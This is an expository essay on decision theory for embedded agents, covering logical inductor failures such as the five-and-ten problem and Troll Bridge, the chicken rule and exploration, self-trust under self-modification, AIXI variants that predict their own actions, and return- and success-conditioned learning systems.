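In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows that the agent may never learn to take the 10 instead of the 5. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are refunded unless the agent performs the act they mention. The trader keeps the expected payoff of taking the 5 at 5 and pushes the expected payoff of taking the 10 down to 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because the contracts about the 5 were priced correctly and the contracts about the 10 are refunded, and it does the same the next day. The other traders have too little money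 to move the prices much, and they can't profit by correcting them.

One reader of the post suggested giving extra money to traders who bet on each act, so that no act's probability gets too low. This doesn't help, because even when the price of "the agent takes the 10" is high, the dominant trader loses money on its mistake only if the agent actually takes the 10.

Garrabrant's construction proves only that a logical inductor can behave like this, and the ones people would build might not. Another reader pointed out that a market would get this particular problem right if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved, because it is easy to prove that taking the 10 yields 10. The example is therefore best read as a simple illustration of what could go wrong when the agent can't prove the results of its acts.

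### Doing what you are sure you won't do

Both failures occur only if the agent doesn't take the 10. The "chicken rule" interferes with this by making a program perform an act at once if it can prove that it won't. If PA proved "I don't take the 10", the program would find the proof and take the 10. PA could prove that too, which would make it inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove "I don't take the 10". It then can't prove "if I take the 10, I get 0" either, because together with "if I take the 10, I get 10", this would imply that the program doesn't take the 10.

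For an agent with credences, the rule is to perform any act to which it gives probability zero. An agent whose credences respect logic will then give every act a positive probability, so Jeffrey's formula always gives a value. The rule also does the agent no harm, since a consistent agent never has to carry it out. But it doesn't stop the dominant trader, because an act can have a positive probability every day without the agent ever performing it.

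The stronger remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent acts at random with some small probability ε. The agent will then sometimes take the 10, so a trader that undervalues the 10 will lose money. Garrabrant reports that an exploring agent converges to taking the 10, except in a fraction of rounds no larger than about ε.

An agent that explores forever will eventually try every option it has, even if one is a button that destroys the world. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent is safer, but it never tests an act that it wrongly believes to be too dangerous.

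Exploration can also lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. Garrabrant's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent. For illustration, suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 multiplied by the market's probability that the agent would take the $5 bill. In 2% of rounds the agent explores by tossing a fair coin, and the market can't distinguish these rounds from the others.

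| The agent's habit | Market's probability of the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 5 | Payoff if it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 unless exploring | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Takes the 10 unless exploring | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The agent would do best to make a habit of taking the 5, which usually pays 104. But with that habit, it takes the 10 only when exploring, and the 10 then pays 109. It concludes that the 10 is better and changes its habit. Once the market reflects the change, the usual payoff falls to 11. Exploring with the 5 now pays only 6, so the agent sees no reason to change back.

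The conditional expectations are accurate in both rows. They describe cases where the agent takes the unusual act by chance, which the market can't predict. A deliberate change of habit would change the market's prediction. Random trembles had the same effect in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where they made an evidential agent behave like a causal one. Garrabrant adds that an exploring agent would learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. While both cooperate, a random defection benefits the agent because the opponent did not predict it. As the agent defects more often, the opponent learns to predict it and the benefit disappears.

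### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule avoids this problem because it adds no random acts. Its weakness appears in Troll Bridge, a problem whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can wade through a stream, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the agent crosses safely. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge will blow it up, an outcome worth −10.

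In the version with credences, the agent gives probability zero to anything that is logically refutable, and it follows these rules:

- If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If its credence that it will not cross is 0, it does not cross.
- Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and if they are equal it does not cross.

The first two rules are the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the first one. Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

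1. Suppose that B is provable.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. Since B is provable, I give no credence to crossing and getting anything other than −10. If my credence in crossing is above zero, crossing has an expected utility of −10, which is worse than 0, so the third rule would have kept me off the bridge. I must have crossed because my credence in crossing was 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
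5. So, given only the first supposition, if I cross, I get −10. This is B.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is now certain of B and expects −10 from crossing, so it wades through the stream instead. Since it doesn't cross, B is true as a material conditional, as is the program's belief about the 10.

The ratio formula does not prevent this problem. The probability of a material conditional is usually higher than the matching conditional probability, but if an agent has proved "not A, or C" and is therefore certain of it, and gives A nonzero credence, P(C|A) must be 1. The chicken rule keeps the agent's credence in crossing above zero, but all of that credence goes to possibilities in which its own reasoning has broken down. Its estimate for crossing therefore reflects only what would happen if it crossed because of such a breakdown.

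The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10. Step 3 needs only a proven value below 0, so the proof still works. If the agent could instead give a probability of 0.001 to its having a dumb reason, it would expect about

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 0.000001 = 9.99

from crossing, and would cross. As things are, it never weighs the risk, because it treats the explosion as certain. Making the agent cross when the expected utilities are equal doesn't help either. The troll can blow up the bridge in that case too, and a similar proof applies.

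The problem also affects agents that explore, if the troll blows up the bridge whenever they cross at random. Demski reports, without proving it, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in every round, before it finds the proof and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, does better. It will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic, but it may never choose to cross if it starts out pessimistic, since its random crossings all end badly.

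Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the smoking lesion problem is like Stalnaker's smoking example, except that the agent knows that smoking is harmless and that a lesion causes both the cancer and the love of smoking. EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, a fault in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion. But the agent starts out knowing the link between smoking and cancer as a fact about people, while the link between crossing and disaster exists only because the agent accepts the proof of it. Demski has often defended EDT against examples like the smoking lesion, but he says those defences don't work here.

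### Whether the refusal is reasonable

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was right. One considered a program that acts only on proofs, and a troll that blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. If this program crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up. Demski accepts that such a program can't be expected to cross, because it can't take a risk, but he objects to its certainty about what would happen if it crossed.

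He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players sacrifice their queens, that bad players would bungle the next four moves, and that she should therefore keep her queen. After some discussion, Demski conceded that this reasoning can be sensible if she has independent evidence that the sacrifice is a bad player's move. It is unreasonable if she calls the move bad only because she would play badly afterwards, and expects to play badly only because the move is bad.

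The agent with credences seems to be in this second position. Its only evidence against crossing is the proof, which works only because the agent would act on it. Another reader observed that an outsider who saw the agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. That seems correct, and it explains why the agent's conditional expectation can be an accurate prediction but a bad guide to its choice.

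Another objection is that real agents don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so the agent might cross before it finds the proof. If "provable" means only "within reach of the agent's own search", the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski replies that the theorem has a bounded form, which also explains why two copies of FairBot cooperate when their searches are limited. This answer is partial, because the bounded form needs extra assumptions to ensure that a limited search doesn't miss the relevant proof. Still, the proof is short, so it would be odd to rely on the agent not noticing it.

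For the same reason, letting the agent stop thinking when thought seems harmful doesn't help much. It would have to stop very early, before its beliefs were good enough for it to tell which thoughts are harmful. Another reader found a gap in Demski's purely logical version, which applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. That step isn't valid in general, and the proof above avoids it by dropping both suppositions before using the theorem.

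### Expectations that differ only under a supposition

Demski's Dutch-book argument gives an agent a reason to keep its counterfactual expectations equal to its conditional ones, but Troll Bridge suggests that it should not calculate one from the other. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes to do both by keeping the two expectations actually equal while allowing them to differ inside a supposition.

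Suppose that an agent chooses by its counterfactual expectations, which are 10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing, and that its conditional expectations are the same. At step 1 of the proof, it supposes that B is provable. On that supposition its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. When it supposes at step 2 that it crosses, step 3 no longer follows, because it may have crossed for the good reason that crossing looked best. In that case the troll would leave the bridge alone, so the agent can't conclude that B is true. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and B is never proved. The agent's actual conditional expectation for crossing stays at 10, equal to its counterfactual expectation, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

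The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does. Followers of EDT don't cross either, so nobody could get across, and refusing to cross would not be a mistake.

Some readers were uneasy about an agent that would ignore a proof that crossing is bad. Demski accepts this drawback in exchange for a solution. He thinks an agent should learn its counterfactual expectations from what happens when it acts, for instance from crossing many similar bridges safely, rather than deduce them. The agent would also never encounter such a proof in reality. The tradeoff seems reasonable, since every way of blocking the argument has to stop some proven conditional from controlling the choice.

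But Demski doesn't show how an agent could come to have these expectations. They would have to approach the conditional expectations as the agent gets good feedback, without being forced to match them under every supposition. His ideas include adding axioms for counterfactuals and introducing a new kind of conditional bet with its own price. Traders in a logical inductor build a bet on C given A out of ordinary bets, so a proof of "not A, or C" immediately makes that bet a sure thing. The new bet would pay out or be called off in the usual way, but its price wouldn't have to respond to such a proof. An agent could then be certain of "not A, or C", think A possible, and still not be certain of C given A. As Demski says, this is a more radical break with the ratio formula than anything philosophers have proposed for conditions of probability zero. When he wrote in 2021, he had constructed neither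 the axioms nor the bet.

### Trust between an agent and its successors

*Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have since formalised proof-based programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and can automatically generate the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. But FairBot never has to work out what would happen if it acted differently, so this work doesn't help determine the value of a rejected act.

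The second obstacle in Garrabrant's post leads more directly to Demski's recent work. An agent knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and again chooses between the 5 and the 10. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if a powerful predictor, who doesn't know the bit, expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. An agent that sees a 0 can't get the reward, so it takes the 10. An agent that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0, so it takes the 10 as well. The predictor foresees this, and the agent never gets the reward. Before learning the bit, the agent would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 on a 0, so it has a reason to rewrite its own program.

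In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent has no such reason. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self, or another agent, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. Löb's theorem makes this trust difficult for agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent would like to prove that whatever its successor proves safe is safe, but if the successor uses the same axioms, the agent can prove this only for claims it can already prove itself. Reasoning with probabilities avoids this obstacle.

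Their theorems are about updateless agents, which choose with their original credences. After an observation o, the simpler version performs the act a that maximises

E(utility | I do a on observing o)

This still evaluates an act by conditioning on one's own performance of it, but it differs from EDT in cases such as counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you get $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it refuses. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

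Demski and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this agent never strictly prefers an act that modifies its own program. The main assumption is that the world is fair, meaning that forcing a later choice by self-modification is worth no more than making that choice when the time comes. Modifying itself is then worth at most as much as the best pair of choices, one now and one later. If the agent believes that its ordinary rule will pick the right later choice, it gains nothing by forcing that choice, even if it doesn't know which choice it will be.

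They admit that the other assumptions are demanding. One rules out coordination failures, such as an agent pressing the wrong button because it expects its later self to press the wrong one too. Another requires the agent to rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

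The theorems also assume that the agent's expectations given each of its acts are sensible, and this assumption fails in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. Using logical inductors to supply such expectations raises new difficulties. A logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, so choosing a policy by those prices would be foolish. In unpublished work, Eisenstat has proposed a modified version in which every change of price counts as conditioning on a sentence that describes the next day's prices. This gives the updateless agent something to treat as an observation. But Eisenstat's conditions still allow a market that assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing, and each time they did change, it would be conditioning on a sentence with probability zero.

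## Learning systems that predict their own actions

An agent can also learn conditional probabilities from experience, by recording what it did and what followed. The standard theory of such agents avoids the problem of zero-probability acts by giving the agent's actions no probabilities. AIXI, a learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each environment takes the agent's actions as inputs and returns percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that best predicted its percepts, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so researchers use it only as a theoretical ideal.

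AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the environment, so it never treats them as evidence about which environment it is in. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is trying to predict, so a complete model of that world would predict the system's actions too.

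### Evidential choice over many steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out how an agent of this kind might choose. In their model, a hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and the next percept e. For a single choice, the evidential and causal probabilities of e are

P(e|a) = sum over s of P(s|a) × P(e|s and a)

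P(e|do a) = sum over s of P(s) × P(e|s and a)

The agent's model must give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's program is deterministic, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on some of its options.

When a decision has several steps, the evidential rule has two versions. An action-evidential agent conditions only on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole plan. Causal decision theory has only one version, because planned interventions are not evidence about anything. Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to remove the parasite before it might meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion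 until it meets a kitten, so it pays the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent conditions on all the histories that fit its plan, so it treats the plan as a set of material conditionals. This led the traveller to plan to walk home if there was no train. Everitt and colleagues exclude such plans by requiring that the agent still prefer the plan at every later step, and once there is no train she prefers a taxi. But her estimate for the taxi plan is still too high, at 8.2 instead of 8, so she would turn down a friend's offer of a lift worth 8.1, which an action-evidential traveller would accept. The action-evidential rule therefore seems better.

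### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter apply the action-evidential rule to AIXI. The hypotheses of their agent, joint AIXI, are programs that produce the whole history, including the agent's actions. After a history h, the agent evaluates an action a by conditioning on it:

P(e|h and a) = sum over i of w_i(h and a) × P_i(e|h and a)

The weight w_i(h and a) is proportional to the prior weight of hypothesis i multiplied by the probability it gave to h followed by a. Taking an action therefore increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it.

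Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. One gives the agent a 0.9 probability of pressing a button and a 0.8 probability of a reward, whether or not it presses. The other gives a 0.1 probability of pressing and a 0.2 probability of a reward. If the agent presses the button, the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, and the probability of a reward is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If it doesn't press, the weights are reversed and the probability is 0.26. Joint AIXI therefore has a reason to press a button that it knows has no effect. AIXI would put the probability of a reward at 0.5 either way.

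Like other evidential agents, joint AIXI needs only ratios of ordinary probabilities, so Lewis's proof doesn't affect it. The ratios are always defined, because at least one program produces any given finite history, and every program has a positive weight. But an action's probability can be extremely small, and the agent's expectations about such an action depend on which programs happen to predict it, so this prior has the same weakness as trembles.

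It is less clear whether joint AIXI learns. In one environment, each percept copies the agent's last action, so the percept is 1 after a 1 and 0 after a 0. AIXI learns this because copying is one of the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI fails to learn it for some sequences of actions. The probability it assigns to the correct percept repeatedly falls below some fixed number less than 1, however long the copying has gone on.

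A small change removes this failure. Some of the hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

Both proofs allow for adversarial actions, meaning the worst possible sequence. No computer program could produce the sequences that prevent learning. Joint AIXI isn't computable either, so it may be able to choose such a sequence, but it might never do so. No one knows how well it would learn from its own choices.

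Wyeth and Hutter also describe an intermediate agent. Its hypotheses again cover actions and percepts, but the agent reweights them only by how well they predict percepts. Pressing the button then leaves the weights at 0.5 each. An action can still be evidence within a single hypothesis, for example about a hidden state that affects both the action and the reward. This agent does learn the copying environment. The example also shows that the distinction between causal and evidential agents depends partly on how one divides uncertainty between hypotheses and the randomness inside them. Everitt and colleagues had found the same for causal agents, whose choices can change when a modeller moves uncertainty out of the hidden state.

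### Self-prediction and reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of those hypotheses describes its behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore had to consider the worst case. Learning is much easier if the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. To meet it, an agent that predicts itself must have hypotheses that include an agent with those same hypotheses.

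Reflective oracles let a learning system predict its own actions. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 above 1/2?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what it answers, which would make any fixed answer wrong. But the oracle may answer at random if the probability is exactly 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer can approximate some of these oracles. The computer's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

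Wyeth and colleagues apply this to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues described in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI learns one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. It takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, rather than planning far ahead. Catt and colleagues argued that it eventually does as well as AIXI. Their proof assumed that the self-model includes Self-AIXI's actual behaviour, but they gave no example where this is true. Wyeth and colleagues give one using a reflective oracle. They also point out that one formula in the original paper does not update on the latest action. Taken literally, the formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal agent rather than an evidential one, though they think this was probably unintended.

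Another assumption was that the agent's predictions are reasonable even for actions it doesn't take. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid this assumption by making Self-AIXI choose at random with some small probability, and they show why this helps. Suppose the agent's forecasts are off by 0.0001 on average, given how it behaves. After an action that it takes 1% of the time, they could be off by 0.01, and after two such actions in a row they could be completely wrong. After an action with probability zero, they could be completely wrong even if the average error were zero. As long as exploration keeps every action's probability above some minimum, all these errors shrink as the average error does.

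Kim and Lee prove that, given a grain of truth, the exploring agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance. The margin can't be zero, because the agent never stops exploring. Their environments respond only to what the agent has done and observed, so the proof doesn't cover a predictor that knows the agent's habits. In that case, exploration led Garrabrant's agent to the wrong conclusion.

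### Agents that expect others to resemble them

Self-AIXI's models of itself and of its environment are independent, so its actions give it no evidence about other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this independence. Each of its agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", which includes the agent, its environment and any other agents. What the agent learns about its own behavior can therefore change its beliefs about how other agents behave.

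In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player 0. Suppose an agent thinks it 90% likely that its opponent will make the same choice that it does. Then

V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

V(defect) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

and it cooperates. An agent with independent models would use the same probability of cooperation for both acts, so defecting would always come out 1 ahead.

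If simpler universes get more weight, a universe with two copies of one program gets more weight than a universe with two unrelated programs, because its description is shorter. The agent therefore doesn't need to start with a special belief that others are like it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a prior of this kind, the agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. This is a good reason to expect evidential reasoning from an agent that models itself as part of the world. It doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, since a causalist could accept the correlation and still defect.

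They also prove that, given a grain of truth, such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's behaviour is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The equilibrium is subjective because these beliefs may be wrong. For example, two agents that always cooperate will learn to predict each other's cooperation, but they may never find out what the other would have done in a round where they themselves defected. Further conditions are needed to ensure that the agents' beliefs about similarity match the facts.

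### Taking one's own action as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues offer their agents as a model of current AI systems, because large neural networks also predict actions and observations together. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, then produces text by choosing from its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong.

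Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize, whether it is box 1 or box 2. The model lacks the expert's information, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its choice, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, although the true probability is 1/2.

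Ortega and colleagues also tested this over repeated choices. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert starts with a credence of 0.2 that machine 3 is the best. Suppose it happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as though the expert had made it, its credence becomes

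(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

so losing has made it more confident in the machine. If it learns only from the result, its credence falls to 1/13. In their three sample runs of the first method, the model settled on the best machine once and mostly repeated a bad choice in the other two. In all three runs of the second method, it ended up playing mostly the best machine.

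Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat its own past actions as interventions and condition only on what it observes. This gives the right answers here, but an evidential agent could also get them by conditioning, if it used the probability of a prize given that *it* opens box 1, knowing that it picked at random. The error comes from using probabilities that describe the expert. It also disappears if the model can see everything that guided the expert, or if it trains on its own behaviour rather than the expert's.

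### Conditioning on a high return

Some AI systems use conditional probabilities in the opposite direction. Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, learns from records of past behaviour to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To make it perform well, a user asks for a high return, and it produces the actions that usually went with one. Where an evidential agent estimates the return given each action, this system estimates the probability of each action given the return:

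P(action | return) = P(return | action) × P(action) / P(return)

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this can select lucky actions instead of good ones. Their example has three actions, equally common in the data. A safe action always returns 1. A small gamble returns 1 half the time and has an expected return of −2.5, so it otherwise returns −6. The third action is a large gamble, which we will suppose is equally likely to return 5 or −15.

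| | Expected return | Probability if asked for 1 | Probability if asked for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Small gamble | −2.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large gamble | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected return of the system | | −0.17 | −5 |

If a user asks for a return of 1, the system takes the small gamble a third of the time, because a third of the records with that return come from small gambles that won. If the user asks for a return of 5, it always takes the worst action. More data would not help, since these probabilities are already exact. An evidential agent with the same data would take the safe action every time.

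P(action) also affects the choice here, although it cancels out in Jeffrey's formula. If the data contained 99 small gambles for every safe action and no large gambles, a system asked for a return of 1 would take the safe action only about 2% of the time.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a system can reliably achieve a target only if conditioning on the target doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does. A return of 1 doesn't meet this condition, because every gambler who got it was lucky. To fix this, they sort the records into groups that carry no information about luck, and label each record with its group's average return. In the example, each action would form a group, and a system asked for an average return of 1 would always choose the safe action. In the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was 1, this raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81. The method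 in effect restores the expected return given each action, which is what EDT uses. It depends on finding the right groups, and *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns that a learned summary of the future can still contain luck that the agent can't reproduce.

Developers of language models often use a simpler version of the idea. They collect a model's answers, keep the successful ones, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation never makes performance worse. For a single choice, exact imitation multiplies each action's probability by its success rate and divides by the overall success rate. Actions that succeed more often than average therefore become more common, and those that succeed less often become rarer.

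The improvement can be very small. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the system starts by choosing them equally often. After conditioning on success, it chooses them with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

Russo extends the guarantee to returns by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and counting each record as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling example, the safe action then succeeds 80% of the time, the small gamble 62.5% and the large one 50%. One round of conditioning raises the expected return from −2.17 to −1.69. If the system repeats the process with fresh data each time, it takes the safe action 91% of the time after ten rounds. People often use a different rule and count only returns above some threshold as successes. Russo shows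 that a moderate threshold can speed up learning, but that a very high one favours volatile actions over good ones, as happens in this example when the system asks for a return of 5.

The guarantee also assumes that the model has the information that guided the behaviour it imitates. In the example of the prize and the frog, the expert always succeeds, but a model that imitates the expert's successes without being given the prize's location succeeds only half the time. This is less of a problem for a language model that learns from its own answers, because it has access to the text that produced them.

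### Actions missing from the data

An imitating system that conditions on success never takes an action that is absent from its data, because the probability of that action given success is zero, however good the action would have been. An evidential agent that learned from the same records would have no value to assign to the action, but the imitating system doesn't need one.

Rare actions have nearly the same problem. Suppose a system succeeds half the time overall, and an action it takes once in a thousand times always succeeds. After one round of conditioning on success, the system takes this action twice in a thousand times. Repeated rounds would make the action common, but only if it appears in the data each time. Russo notes that the method includes no forced exploration, so progress can stop if the system settles on a poor set of actions.

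These results describe exact conditional probabilities, which a neural network only approximates. When a user asks for a return that nobody has achieved, the exact probability is undefined, but the network still produces an output. That output depends on how the network generalises from other cases, and nothing in its training data shows whether the output is right.
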